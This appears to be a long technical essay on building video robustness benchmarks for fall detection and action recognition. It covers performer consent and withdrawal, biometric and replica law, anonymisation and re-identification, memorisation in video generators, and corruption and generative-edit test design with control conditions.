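Researchers can use a benchmark to compare a model tested today with one tested last year only if the clips stay the same. Performers' right to withdraw means that the clips may change. Suppose model A gets 1,536 of the 1,920 clips right and model B gets 1,512. One of the eight performers then withdraws, and her 240 clips are removed. Model A had got 216 of those right and model B only 168, perhaps because B is less accurate on people of her build. The makers replace her with a spare performer of similar age and build, on whose clips A scores 204 and B scores 180, so the two models now tie at 1,524.

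| Release | Performers | Clips | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, original cast | 8 | 1,920 | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| 1.1, one performer removed | 7 | 1,680 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 1.2, spare performer added | 8 | 1,920 | 79.4% | 79.4% |

Neither model changed, yet A led in the first release, B led in the second and they tied in the third. With only eight performers, A's original lead was never solid, but leaderboards rank models on leads of that size. The effect of a removal follows from a short formula:

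change in score = (S − s) × w/(1 − w)

Here S is the model's score on all clips, s is its score on the withdrawn performer's clips, and w is the share of clips she appears in. With eight performers, w is 1/8 and model A loses 1.4 points. With 48 performers and 40 clips each, the same difference between S and s would lower A's score by only 0.2 points, and A would stay ahead. A larger cast is therefore also the best protection against withdrawals.

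Versioned releases make the remaining changes visible. Every published score should carry a version number, and the makers should store each model's answer for each clip. After a performer withdraws, they can delete the answers for that performer's clips and recompute the old scores on the rest, even for models that no longer exist. Spare performers keep the benchmark at full size, but they have to film everything in advance. At 16 hours per performer, two spares would add 32 hours to the 128-hour shoot. Every model also has to be run on the replacement clips, so a retired model can't get a score on release 1.2.

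None of this recalls a clip that somebody has already downloaded. Xiang and colleagues note that some datasets continue to circulate in derivative forms after their makers have quietly retracted them. An access agreement helps because the makers know whom to contact and users have a duty to delete their copies. In October 2026, for example, Sony's *Website Terms of Use* announced that FHIBE had moved to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform, ended all earlier download licences and required users to delete their copies. Mozilla says its own speech dataset, Common Voice, has also required an account and accepted terms since October 2025. But dataset makers can't check whether users have deleted every copy, and someone who received a copy from a friend hasn't signed the agreement.

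Scoring on a server gives more control. Researchers submit a model, and the makers run it on clips that never leave their machines and publish only the result. Deleting a performer's clips then leaves no copies elsewhere. But companies rarely hand over their best models. If the makers instead send the clips to a company's own service, that company becomes a recipient, and the consent form has to say so. For a new fall benchmark, it would probably be best to release a few sample clips from performers who accept permanent release and keep the rest on a server.

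### The law in late 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Article 7 requires benchmark makers to be able to prove consent and to make withdrawing it as easy as giving it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use unlawful, so published scores can normally stand. If makers must erase personal data they have published, Article 17 also requires them to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data. The article makes an exception where erasure would seriously impair research, but makers who promised performers they could withdraw shouldn't plan to rely on it.

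Footage of a person is personal data, but under Article 4 of the GDPR it becomes biometric data only when technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, which can include gait, allows someone to identify the person. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, and explicit consent is the obvious exception for a benchmark. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, so benchmark makers should check the current wording before they draft a consent form.

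Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act is narrower but has harsher penalties. It covers voiceprints and scans of face or hand geometry, but it doesn't list gait. Before collecting such data, a private organisation must explain the purpose and duration in writing and obtain a written release, which can be electronic. It may not sell or otherwise profit from the data, even with consent. It must destroy the data once the purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with it, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since a 2024 amendment, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as a single violation.

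The act excludes photographs, and that exclusion might also cover video frames. However, in *Rivera v. Google* (2017), a federal court in Illinois let a claim proceed over face templates that software had computed from photographs. A benchmark that supplies face measurements with its clips is therefore at greater legal risk than one that supplies only the clips. FHIBE accepted no participants who lived in Illinois, Texas, Washington or California. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason, but all four states regulate biometric data, and legal risk is the most likely explanation.

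Rules on digital replicas govern what happens to the footage later. Section 927 of California's Labor Code, in force since January 2025, treats a performance as a replica if a computer has materially altered its fundamental character. Turning a fall into a stabbing would probably meet that test, but dimming the lights hardly would. The section makes a contract term covering a replica unenforceable if the replica replaces work the performer would otherwise have done in person, the contract does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the way the law requires. New York has a similar rule in section 5-302 of its General Obligations Law.

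These rules leave a gap for benchmarks. If the makers would never have filmed an edited clip with the performer, the clip may not replace any of her work, so she can't count on the statute and must rely on the limits in her contract. New York's older Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a person's picture or voice for advertising or trade without written consent, may also help. Oetken let Lehrman and Sage's claims under that law proceed but dismissed most of their trademark and copyright claims.

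### The unions, and the case for public footage

Performers' unions want consent and payment for each new use, and have found AI training the hardest point to win. SAG-AFTRA's *Instagram Live Q & A on AI* explains that the American actors' union could not get an outright ban on AI training in its 2023 negotiations, and that no Hollywood guild won an explicit right to consent to it. The union kept its right to argue that existing law or contracts already forbid such training. In Britain, the union Equity launched its Stop AI Stealing the Show campaign because the industry had no agreed terms. Mathilde Pavis, an expert on AI and intellectual property quoted in The Conversation, objects that contracts were making new demands of performers without offering more in return. A benchmark maker can meet that objection by pricing filming, public release and permission to edit separately.

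Many dataset builders don't ask the people in their footage for consent. Most of the 27 datasets that Xiang and colleagues compared with FHIBE came from the web or from other scraped collections, and only four mentioned consent from the people shown. There is a serious case for using public footage. Researchers can't arrange to film a genuine accident, and acted ones can mislead. *From Sports to Safety* reports that its model detected the staging. Scraped images are also more varied and cost far less than $74 each. Under the GDPR, consent is only one possible legal basis, and a research team may be able to rely on its legitimate interests instead, if these outweigh the interests of the people shown.

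Public availability or an open licence is the weakest basis for assuming that the people in a video consent to its use. Xiang and colleagues point out that a Creative Commons licence does not resolve privacy concerns, and the person who grants it is often not the person in the picture. If a man slips on an icy step, his neighbour may upload the video. Even people who post videos of themselves have not agreed to every later use. Olga Loiek, a Ukrainian student with a YouTube channel about wellness, discovered that someone had turned her videos into an avatar of a Russian woman seeking a Chinese husband (Fortune, 2024).

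A benchmark built without consent can also change after release. Dataset creators withdrew seven well-known datasets in the FHIBE comparison entirely, usually without saying why, though criticism of scraping was growing. Kinetics, a large collection of human actions, consists of links to YouTube videos, so clips drop out whenever uploaders delete them. Using a small set of found clips of genuine falls seems justifiable because actors can't supply the same evidence, provided the clips are kept on a scoring server, there is a public address for removal requests, and the benchmark's creators try to reach the people shown. That argument is much weaker for walking across a room or sitting down, which a paid performer can do just as well.

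## Hiding or replacing the people in the footage

Some clips, such as one of a genuine fall in a care home, are too valuable to leave out of a benchmark but too revealing to publish. Hiding the person who falls may let the benchmark's makers share the clip more widely. But this also removes information that a model needs, and software may still recognise the person from what is left.

Researchers use person re-identification software to measure the risk of recognition. The software matches people across recordings by build, clothing, hair and gait as well as by face. Researchers anonymise clips, have the software pick the most similar person from a gallery for each one, and count how often it picks the right person.

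### Blurring or swapping the face

Face blurring uses a detector to draw a box around each face in every frame and a filter to blur the pixels inside the box, so any face the detector misses stays visible. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial face detector on 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection for training and testing object classifiers, and then paid workers to correct its boxes. They found 562,626 faces. In 500 photographs from the ten categories with the most faces, the detector missed 43 faces, and 19 were still missing after the workers' corrections.

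Models that Yang and colleagues trained and tested on blurred photographs named the right object only 0.7 percentage points less often, on average, than models trained and tested on the originals. Accuracy fell much more for objects that people hold to their faces. For masks and harmonicas, the right answer was missing from the model's five best guesses in almost 9% more of the photographs.

Face-swapping software instead generates a new face, ideally with the same pose and expression, so the footage shows an ordinary-looking person with no smeared patch. Blurring rules out any test of expression or gaze, and it prevents a fall detector from using the closed eyes of a person on the floor as a cue. Swapping is also risky for such tests, because the software may not copy the real expression accurately. The new face may also differ in age or skin tone from the neck and hands, which spoils a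 test of either factor.

Neither method protects people well against re-identification. Sun, Barkataki and colleagues (*ReGenHuman*, 2026) anonymised 500 short recordings of pedestrians and used software to search for the same people in untouched recordings. They also had a video-language model answer questions about other videos before and after each treatment. The table gives the share of people that the software recognised and the change in the model's accuracy, in percentage points.

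| Treatment | Recognised, same clothes | Recognised, other clothes | Everyday video questions | Medical video questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred face | 100.0% | 86.6% | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Artificial face | 100.0% | 90.8% | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Blurred body | 50.0% | 40.0% | −5.4 | −5.2 |
| Blacked-out body | 7.6% | 17.4% | −5.3 | −15.7 |
| Generated body | 3.2% | 1.4% | −2.9 | −5.3 |

*Generative Video Anonymization* (Chen, Thaqi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in other footage. Swapping faces cut face recognition's success rate from 98.4% to 22.4%, but software that uses the whole body still found the right person 97.5% of the time.

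Footage can look anonymous to a human viewer without protecting privacy. Software still recognised 84.8% of Sun and colleagues' pedestrians in other clothes after their whole bodies were pixelated. A small loss of accuracy can also be a sign of weak privacy protection. FADM, an older tool for replacing bodies, lowered accuracy on the everyday questions by only 1.8 points, but the software still recognised 86.4% of the people in other clothes, probably because FADM had barely changed them.

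### Masking the body or keeping only a skeleton

To mask a body, the makers use a segmentation model to outline the person in each frame, then fill the outline with black or grey. This removes the face, skin and clothes, so the clips can't be used to test any of them. But the outline still moves like the person. In Chen, Thaqi and colleagues' test on 50 clips, gait recognition software identified 21.3% of the masked people, compared with the 2% expected from guessing among 50.

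Masking can also stop a fall detector from working. Many systems locate a person before judging what that person is doing, but a standard person detector found only 8.1% of the people after masking. A missed fall in a masked clip is therefore almost no evidence of how well the detector would perform in the care home.

A skeleton dataset goes further by replacing the video with the coordinates of the shoulders, elbows, knees and other joints, which pose software estimates in each frame. This removes the room and the clothes, but also most of the factors that a robustness benchmark varies. Dim light, for example, can affect the result only through errors in locating the joints. Models that need video also can't use the coordinates.

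Even skeleton coordinates contain personal information. *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition* (2021) showed that widely used skeleton datasets leak private attributes such as gender. *Adversary-Guided Motion Retargeting for Skeleton Anonymization* (2024) trained an action-recognition network to identify the actor instead, and it was right 85% of the time. Transferring each movement to a different body cut that to between 6% and 12%, depending on the version of the method. Another method cut it to 3%, but with about seven times the squared error in the movement. That much error is a serious drawback for fall detection, which depends on the body's speed and posture.

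### Putting someone else in the scene

Replacing the person keeps a visible body in the clip. The simplest method paints an artificial surface over each body part, so the figure keeps the original outline and pose. *Unmasking Performance Gaps* (2025) applied this method to surveillance video. *Leveraging Synthetic Data for Video-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), a thesis by OmniFall's lead author, Schneider, uses a full avatar. His software estimates the person's 3D pose, renders a computer-made body in that pose, paints the real person out of the video and puts the avatar in their place. An image generator then makes the avatar look more natural.

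The newest methods use a video generator to create the replacement. Sun and colleagues fill the person's outline with grey, draw a skeleton on top and give the result to the generator with a written description of the clip. None of the person's original pixels reach the generator. In their method, MOSAIC, Chen, Thaqi and colleagues also grey out the person but draw no skeleton. They ask the generator for a new person who differs from the original in gender, age group, build, skin tone and clothing.

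The two teams disagree about how well ReGenHuman, the method of Sun and colleagues, protects people. Both used versions of the same re-identification software. Sun and colleagues report that 1.4% of people remained recognisable in other clothes, while Chen, Thaqi and colleagues report 80.8% on OpenHumanVid, an existing collection of videos of people, and 33.2% on their own recordings of museum visitors, which is no lower than the figure for the untouched recordings. Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap. Sun and colleagues searched for each person in separate recordings, whereas Chen, Thaqi and colleagues compared the start of an original clip with the end of its anonymised copy, where the same scenery may help the software. Scenery can't explain everything, because MOSAIC scored 19.5% on the same OpenHumanVid clips. The written description may also help identify people,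 since in one clip ReGenHuman gave the new woman the original woman's dress.

Chen, Thaqi and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method, so I would not treat the 80.8% figure as conclusive. But a benchmark maker can't rely on the 1.4% figure either, and should attack a sample of the actual clips before releasing them.

Gait is harder to hide than clothing because a test of actions has to preserve the movement. Gait recognition still identified 70.2% of people in footage altered by ReGenHuman and 42.6% in footage altered by MOSAIC. MOSAIC hid gait better, but its replacement people matched the original posture much less closely than ReGenHuman's (0.54 against 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). A replacement that sits where the original person knelt could change the correct answer from "fallen" to "sitting".

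Timing can also change. MOSAIC keeps at most 81 frames, spread across the clip, so a ten-second clip filmed at 30 frames a second drops to about eight frames a second, and a one-second fall is shown in about eight frames. In Chen, Thaqi and colleagues' test, ReGenHuman kept every third frame up to a limit of 49, which covers only the first five seconds of such a clip. A person who stays on the floor for ten seconds would appear to be there for much less time.

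Any replacement also rules out tests of the performer's real skin tone, age, build or clothing, because the software replaces them with generated ones. It can also add injuries. In one medical clip, ReGenHuman produced a misshapen foot that may or may not be in a cast.

The home and the voice need separate treatment. Schneider protects the background by adding noise while a model trains, which limits what the finished model can reveal about a room but doesn't make the clips safe to publish. ReGenHuman has a second mode that also regenerates the background, but that changes the scene, which the makers may want to test. None of these methods alters the soundtrack, so the makers should remove speech themselves.

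### Anonymising is a perturbation too

Suppose a fall detector catches 90% of falls in daylight and 80% by lamplight on the original clips, but 84% and 62% on masked copies. Someone who has only the masked copies will attribute a 22-point drop to lamplight, although the drop on the originals is 10 points. The other 12 points come from masking, which lowers detection more in lamplight, perhaps because the segmentation model cuts off an arm. If masking had lowered detection by six points in both lights, the difference between daylight and lamplight would still have been 10 points.

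The institution that holds the originals can check for this by running the same unchanged model on both versions of every clip, in every condition, and publishing all four figures. It should test several models, since masking may severely impair a detector that first locates a person but barely affect one that uses the whole frame. As with scoring on a server, the institution doesn't have to release the originals.

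Sun and colleagues used this design, giving one fixed model the same questions about original and anonymised clips. Their result may still overstate ReGenHuman's performance, because they wrote the questions for the medical videos from detailed descriptions of the clips. The generator also works from a detailed description, which may have contained some of the answers. The everyday questions avoid this problem because they came from an existing test.

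The 0.7-point loss on ImageNet doesn't measure how an existing model will perform on blurred faces, because Yang and colleagues trained new models for each kind of photograph. Retraining can change scores by itself. Accuracy on Eskimo dogs fell by 12.8 points and accuracy on Siberian huskies rose by 16.9, although most of those photographs contain no human face. The two breeds look nearly identical, and the new models labelled more of the dogs as huskies.

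Scenery can hide the damage that anonymising does. Schneider trained action recognition models on several versions of three datasets, with the following accuracy in percent. (For Toyota Smarthome, the figure is an average over the types of action.)

| Content of the clips | NTU RGB+D | Toyota Smarthome | UCF-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people in the scene | 83.8 | 52.7 | 97.6 |
| Scene with the people painted out | 9.9 | 10.6 | 93.0 |
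| Avatar without the scene | 54.8 | 8.8 | 46.8 |
| Avatar in the scene | 68.3 | 26.7 | 94.7 |
| More natural avatar in the scene | 75.4 | 39.5 | 95.4 |

On UCF-101, a collection of YouTube clips, the model recognised 93% of the actions with nobody in the picture, so replacing the people could hardly lower its accuracy much. *StablePrivacy* (2026) raises the same concern and reports results on UCF-101 with the backgrounds blacked out. Accuracy was then 58.0% with replaced people and 64.1% with the real ones, a loss that the backgrounds had largely hidden.

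NTU RGB+D is a better guide for staged falls, because its actors perform in plain offices where the background offers few clues to the action. Even the more natural avatars lowered the score there by 8.4 points. Schneider does not say whether he altered the test clips as well as the training clips, so some of that drop may come from training on avatars and testing on real people.

For staged footage, it is usually better to get proper consent and leave the performers as they are. Replacing people makes more sense for footage of real falls that the makers could not otherwise share, if they also publish the scores from the original footage.

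### Learning actions without real people

A more ambitious idea is to do without real people from the start. In *How Transferable are Video Representations Based on Synthetic Data?*, Kim, Mishra and colleagues (2022) trained models on rendered people and found that the models fell short mainly where objects and scenery reveal the action. Zhong, Mishra and colleagues (2023) therefore added real scenery in *Learning Human Action Recognition Representations Without Real Humans*. They painted the people out of 150,000 clips of human actions and trained a model to fill in hidden parts of the emptied videos. They then trained it to name actions, using both these videos and a similar number of clips with rendered people.

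After further training on six ordinary action datasets, the model averaged 67.0% accuracy, compared with 68.1% for a model first trained on real people and 64.5% for one first trained on rendered people alone. The result is impressive, but it applies only to the first stage of training, because all six datasets used for the final training and testing show real people.

Later, the OmniFall model trained only on generated falls used no real people in its final training stage. But according to Schneider's thesis, it started from a network already trained on Kinetics, a set of YouTube clips of real people. The two projects show that artificial people can replace real ones at either stage of training, but neither project replaced them at both.

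### Real people behind generated ones

Generated video can raise two privacy concerns even though the people in it don't exist. A generated person may resemble a real one, and the generator may have learned from videos of people who never agreed to that use. The second concern can remain even if nobody in the benchmark's clips resembles a real person.

Resemblance can happen by chance, but the better-documented cause is memorisation, where a generator reproduces part of its training data. Rahman, Perera and Patel (2024), in *Frame by Familiar Frame*, compared the output of four early video generators with UCF-101, on which all four had trained. The closest matches scored between 0.59 and 0.74 on a similarity scale where an exact copy scores 1 and unrelated clips score about 0.08. The two generators with the highest similarity were also among the best on a standard measure of video quality,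 because that measure gives better scores to output that resembles the training data.

UCF-101 has only about 13,000 clips, and small training sets encourage copying. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, tested four text-to-video generators trained on WebVid-10M, a far larger collection. They compared every frame of a generated clip with every frame of a training video and counted the clip as a copy if the most similar pair passed a threshold. To detect copied motion, they compared the direction each part of the picture moved over several consecutive frames, ignoring still shots and simple camera pans. Both measures matched human judgments well.

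Depending on the generator, between 3.8% and 20.2% of clips copied visual content and between 19% and 33% copied motion. The researchers chose the 500 prompts to provoke copying, using captions from the most duplicated training videos. The copied motion also included a waving flag and a passing aeroplane, so the motion rates don't measure how often generated people walk like someone in the training set. Still, Rahman and colleagues are right to list copied faces and gaits among the risks, since either could identify a person.

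*VMDT* (2025) compared generated clips with the training videos for 1,000 captions. VideoCrafter2, one of the generators that Chen, Liu and colleagues had tested, had an average similarity of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. An average like that can hide a few close copies, which are what matter to the people in them. *VidLeaks* (2026) describes a way to test whether a generator was trained on a particular video. The tester has the generator produce a clip from the video's caption and checks whether the result is unusually close to the original. This bears on the second concern, because someone could use the test to look for evidence that a company had trained on their footage.

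Outsiders can search for copies only if they have the training videos. Chen, Liu and colleagues note that some of their generators were also trained on private collections, so the true rates of copying may be higher. A benchmark maker who uses a commercial generator usually doesn't have access to its training videos either.

Generated video may still carry a far lower privacy risk per clip than filmed video. Every staged clip shows a real person, whereas an ordinary prompt for a fall in an invented kitchen is much less likely to trigger a copy than the caption of a heavily duplicated video. If one clip in 1,000 reproduced a recognisable person, a set of 12,000 generated clips would contain about 12 such cases. The small number is a good argument for generated video, but unlike performers, the people copied have not agreed to appear.

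Makers can estimate roughly how high the risk could be by searching online for the faces in a random sample of clips. If they check 300 clips and find no match, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 120 clips in 12,000. The search would also miss anyone whose pictures are not online.

A man whose home videos were used to train a generator without his permission has a valid objection even if the generator rarely copies its training footage and none of its output looks like him. Only training the generator on properly licensed footage would avoid this objection. It also applies when a generator supplies the replacement people in anonymised clips. Sun and colleagues caution that researchers have not yet established whether these people can be traced to the generator's training data, so hiding one person could, in rare cases, expose another.

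## Editing real footage to add perturbations

Software can change the people, light, weather or room in a clip. If a benchmark's makers have one good clip of a fall in daylight, they can produce noisy, foggy and night-time copies without asking anyone to fall again. Every copy shows the same movement, so it avoids the differences between takes that complicate staged footage. But the makers have to check that the software made the changes they wanted and no others.

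### Noise, blur and other digital corruptions

The simplest edits are digital corruptions, fixed calculations that damage the picture in the same way whatever it shows. A colour clip is a series of frames, and each pixel in a frame holds three numbers, for red, green and blue. The makers pick a corruption, choose five strengths for it, run every test clip through each strength and save the copies, so that all models face identical damage. Schiappa and colleagues used recipes of this kind:

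- For Gaussian noise, the software draws a random number from a bell curve for each pixel and adds it to the pixel's value. Higher severity means a wider curve. For impulse noise, it overwrites a growing share of the pixels.
- To imitate a lens that is out of focus, it spreads each pixel over a small disk, whose radius grows with severity. Motion blur smears each pixel in one direction instead.
- For compression, it saves the clip at lower and lower quality in JPEG or in the video formats MPEG-1 and MPEG-2.
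- For lost frames, it skips frames at varying intervals. It can also freeze the picture by showing the previous frame again, and higher severity makes this happen more often.
- For camera shake, it cuts a window of 224 by 224 pixels out of a frame of 256 by 256 and moves the window at random from frame to frame. It can also turn each frame by a random angle, from a range that widens with severity.

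The benchmark's makers can usually reuse the original label because these perturbations don't change what happened in front of the camera. A woman who trips on a rug still trips on it in the noisy copy. At high severity, though, the label may no longer fit the clip. A fall takes about a second, so a long freeze can skip it entirely, and heavy noise can hide a dark figure on a dark carpet. A few people should therefore watch a sample of clips at severity 5, and if they can't see the fall, the makers should weaken that level.

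Unlike still photographs, video can suffer damage that spreads between frames. Video formats store many frames as changes from earlier ones, so one lost packet of data can spoil the frames that follow. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2021) therefore separated damage that depends on a single frame, such as fog, from damage that depends on several, such as packet loss. They tested twelve corruptions at five severities. The accuracy of TimeSformer, the best model they tested on a set of YouTube action clips, dropped from 82.2% to 55.3% in fog but only to 81.1% when the frame rate changed.

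Benchmark makers also have to decide whether a perturbation should change from frame to frame. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (2026) describes a suite that keeps the same noise pattern in every frame of a clip, while in *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), added snow changes independently from one frame to the next. The choice should depend on the cause being simulated. A smear on the lens stays in place, but most sensor noise changes with every frame, so a fixed noise pattern looks more like dirt on glass than noise from a cheap camera.

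Each of the five levels should also degrade the video more than the one before, but few readers can check this from a description. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* tests it for four of its corruptions on ten pairs of frames, using two standard measures of similarity to the original picture and a measure of how much neighbouring frames differ. A benchmark's makers could repeat that test in an afternoon.

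### What 90 perturbations revealed

Schiappa and colleagues applied 18 types of damage at five severities, or 90 perturbations, to the test clips of four action datasets, producing about 4.3 million clips. HMDB51, UCF101 and Kinetics-400 cover sports and everyday activities. The fourth dataset, Something-Something v2 (SSv2), shows people handling objects. The researchers tested four convolutional networks, which build up a representation of a scene from small patches, and two transformers, which can relate distant parts of a clip directly.

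The table gives relative robustness, the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps. Each range runs from the worst model to the best. Only four of the six models were tested on SSv2.

| Perturbation | Kinetics-400 | SSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.53–0.91 | 0.22–0.67 |
| Constant tilt | 0.65–0.87 | 0.71–0.76 |
| Random tilt in each frame | 0.83–0.97 | 0.10–0.73 |
| Skipped frames | 0.92–0.96 | 0.60–0.98 |
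| Skipped frames, played backwards | 0.92–0.96 | 0.22–0.46 |

The transformers were generally more robust. Under noise on Kinetics, they kept 84% and 91% of their accuracy, while the convolutional networks kept 53% to 62%. But on SSv2, the convolutional network X3D (3.8 million parameters) was more robust to noise than the transformer TimeSformer (122 million).

Yi and colleagues found that robustness rose with model size, but Schiappa and colleagues concluded that larger models aren't necessarily more robust. Yi and colleagues also found that training on corrupted clips could make models worse, while Schiappa and colleagues found that it helped some convolutional networks but not the transformer they tried. The two teams used different models, data and corruptions, so neither team's results are safe to generalize.

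Differences between the datasets explain much of the table. Many Kinetics actions are recognisable from a single frame, so the order of the frames hardly matters. A random tilt reduced accuracy less on Kinetics than a constant one, probably because it leaves some frames nearly upright. On SSv2 a model has to follow the movement, and the same random tilt cut one network's accuracy to a tenth of its original level.

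Playing a clip backwards can turn one action into another, which distorts the score if the label stays the same. On SSv2, TimeSformer kept 98% of its accuracy when the software skipped frames, but reversing the frames as well cut this to 46%. If a reversed clip shows a box closing but the label still reads "opening", a model that correctly reports closing gets no credit, so part of the apparent weakness is a labelling error. The same error would make a fall detector look perfectly robust if it wrongly reported a fall in the reversed clip. Benchmark makers should relabel reversed clips or leave them out.

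None of these copies adds a performer. Ninety versions of the 1,920 staged clips would still show only eight people.

### Newer suites for video-language models

Video-language models answer written questions about a clip, so they can be tested in ways that a plain fall detector can't. PVRBench, which He and colleagues introduced in *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?*, has twelve perturbations in four groups: lighting, camera motion, occlusion and weather. The software uses the depth of the scene to place obstacles plausibly in the foreground, rather than covering the whole frame evenly. In driving clips, simulated rain distorts the view as drops on a windscreen would. The effects also move coherently from frame to frame.

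Every model scored lowest with occlusion. Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, dropped from 51% on clean clips to 28% with occlusion and to 33% on average. The largest loss in the study, 35%, is this average drop of 18 percentage points as a share of the model's starting accuracy. PVRBench also has a language model grade the reasoning behind each answer, which can reveal a lucky guess. However, He and colleagues name GPT-4o as a possible grader, and GPT-4o is also one of the models tested.

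In *MVTamperBench*, Agarwal, Panda and colleagues (2024) damaged one second in the middle of each of 3,487 clips. They removed it, covered it with a black rectangle, turned it upside down, repeated it or replaced it with a second from another video. They then asked 45 models whether the clip showed signs of tampering. Some models had F1 scores below 0.1 and others above 0.8. The damage changes the right answer from no to yes, so this isn't a robustness test in the usual sense. It would still be useful for fall detection, because a device that can report a blocked camera is safer than one that reports no falls when its camera is blocked. The same edits would make a poor test of whether a model can detect falls, since the damaged second might contain the fall.

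Every suite should copy DriveBench in also testing models without a picture, as a control. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested twelve models on driving questions with clean pictures, with pictures corrupted in 15 ways and with no picture. The pictures are single frames, so the results don't cover motion. Without a picture, models often scored about as well as they did with clean ones. They could guess from general knowledge and the wording of the questions. In the dataset that supplied the questions, "going straight" was also the right answer to about 79% of questions about the car's next move. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for DriveBench.

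A small drop in score under fog may therefore mean only that the model wasn't using the picture even without fog. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites this dependence on language and describes a newer suite, USB, with 20 perturbations for unstructured driving scenes. For falls, the equivalent control is to ask the usual questions about black clips. If a model scores 70% on those and 72% in fog, its fog score provides almost no information about its visual ability.

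### Editing with a generative model

The benchmark's makers need a generative editor, rather than a filter, to make a filmed fall appear in a different bedroom. A generative editor is a model that takes a clip and an instruction and redraws some or all of the picture. The makers might ask for another background, a dark tracksuit, night outside the window or a chair beside the bed.

In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied an early version of the idea to still photographs of animals. They separated each animal from its background, filled the hole and redrew the scene with a diffusion model, which builds pictures by removing noise in steps. They blended the animal back in at every step. Busier backgrounds lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by 9.23 percentage points on average. When they changed an animal's size, the pictures' distance from real photographs on a standard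 measure was 32.59 with blending and 50.64 with simple pasting.

Editing can separate causes that staged footage can't. A real padded coat may change how hard a performer falls as well as how she looks, but an editor can add the coat and leave the fall as it was. The edited clip tests the effect of appearance alone, though the coat may not fold or cushion her as a real one would. The performer must also have agreed to this kind of edit.

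An edited clip should pass four checks before it enters the benchmark. The makers should first check that the label is still correct, because a mislabelled clip is useless however good it looks. A new background can turn a floor into a bed, for instance, so that a fall looks like someone lying down. The makers ask someone who hasn't seen the original to label the edited clip, and they reject it if the labels differ.

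The next step is to check that the requested change took place. If a night edit fails unnoticed, an easy daylight clip stays in the night set and makes every model look more robust than it is. Measuring average brightness catches the worst failures in night edits, while an object detector or a human viewer can check edits involving a chair. When an image edit fails, the pipeline in *CounterVid* (2026) has a language model write a fundamentally different instruction, which must include "Keep everything else unchanged".

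Such a clause is only a request, so the makers must also check for unwanted changes. If the edit concerns one object, they can compare the pixels everywhere else with the original. A night edit changes every pixel, so they should instead compare the positions of the person's joints and the outlines of the furniture. There is a trade-off between making the requested change and preserving the rest of the clip. In *Causally Steered Diffusion for Automated Video Counterfactual Generation* (2025), an editor called Tune-A-Video made the requested changes effectively but was the worst at preserving everything else.

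Similarity to the original can't replace these separate checks, because a clip the editor left unchanged would score highest. For the *Physics-Aware Video Instance Removal Benchmark* (2026), people rated edits separately on instruction following, picture quality and unwanted changes. The ratings showed that two weak editors were weak for different reasons. DiffuEraser often blurred the picture, while CoCoCo often failed to follow the instruction.

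The last check is stability over time. A tracksuit that flickers between black and navy may cause errors in a detector that otherwise handles dark clothes well. Stepping through the clip frame by frame reveals flicker that normal playback hides. Changes can also come at the wrong moment. *PhyCoVE* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven editors on nine cases in which an object had to be removed partway through a clip. In 44 of the 63 results, the object was gone before the stated frame.

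Rejecting clips can also bias the comparison between edited and original footage. If only 300 of 500 night edits are usable, those 300 probably show simpler scenes, with one person and little furniture. The makers should calculate the daylight score from the same 300 originals, not from all 500, and publish how many clips failed each check.

### The empty edit

A clip can pass all four checks and still carry faint traces of the editor, such as smoother skin, softer edges or slightly altered motion. The makers measure the effect of these traces by running each clip through the editor with an instruction to change nothing, then testing the model on the result. This empty edit serves the same purpose as a repeat take under unchanged lighting.

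Suppose a fall detector gets 80% of the original daylight clips right, 76% after the empty edit and 70% after the night edit. The detector lost 4 points on clips that were still in daylight, so at most 6 of the 10 points lost after the night edit can be attributed to night. Without the empty edit as a control, a reader would attribute all 10 to night.

That limit assumes that the night edit does at least as much incidental damage as the empty edit. It usually will, because it redraws more of the picture, so the true effect of night may be below 6 points. But darkness might hide some of the damage, in which case the limit would be too low. A stricter control is an edit that also redraws much of the room but shouldn't make a fall harder to see, such as repainting the walls in a similar shade.

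| Version of the clips | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Original daylight | 80% | 0 |
| Empty edit | 76% | 4 |
| Repainted walls | 73% | 7 |
| Night | 70% | 10 |

In these invented figures, the detector's scores on the night edit and on an edit that should have been harmless differ by only 3 points, so the claim that night makes the detector fail looks much weaker.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. In 1,000 clips, a 4-point drop in accuracy could mean that the empty edit made 70 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct. The editor would then have changed the outcome of 100 clips, not 40, so the makers should publish both numbers.

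The empty edit needs the same settings as the real one. Some software may return the file unchanged when there is nothing to do, which would make the editor look harmless. The clips in the test by Yue and colleagues last four seconds (96 frames at 24 frames a second). If an editor can handle only clips of that length, the makers have to cut a ten-second fall into pieces and rejoin them, and the empty edit must go through the same cuts.

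Direct evidence for this control comes from still images and older technology. *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (2023) reports a test in which an image generator reconstructed photographs of animal faces without editing them. The copies looked very similar to the originals, but classifiers trained on them were more than five percentage points less accurate. The generator had lost fine detail that classifiers use but people don't notice. Current video editors may lose less, but nobody can tell how much by looking, so a benchmark's makers have to repeat the control for each editor and each model they test.

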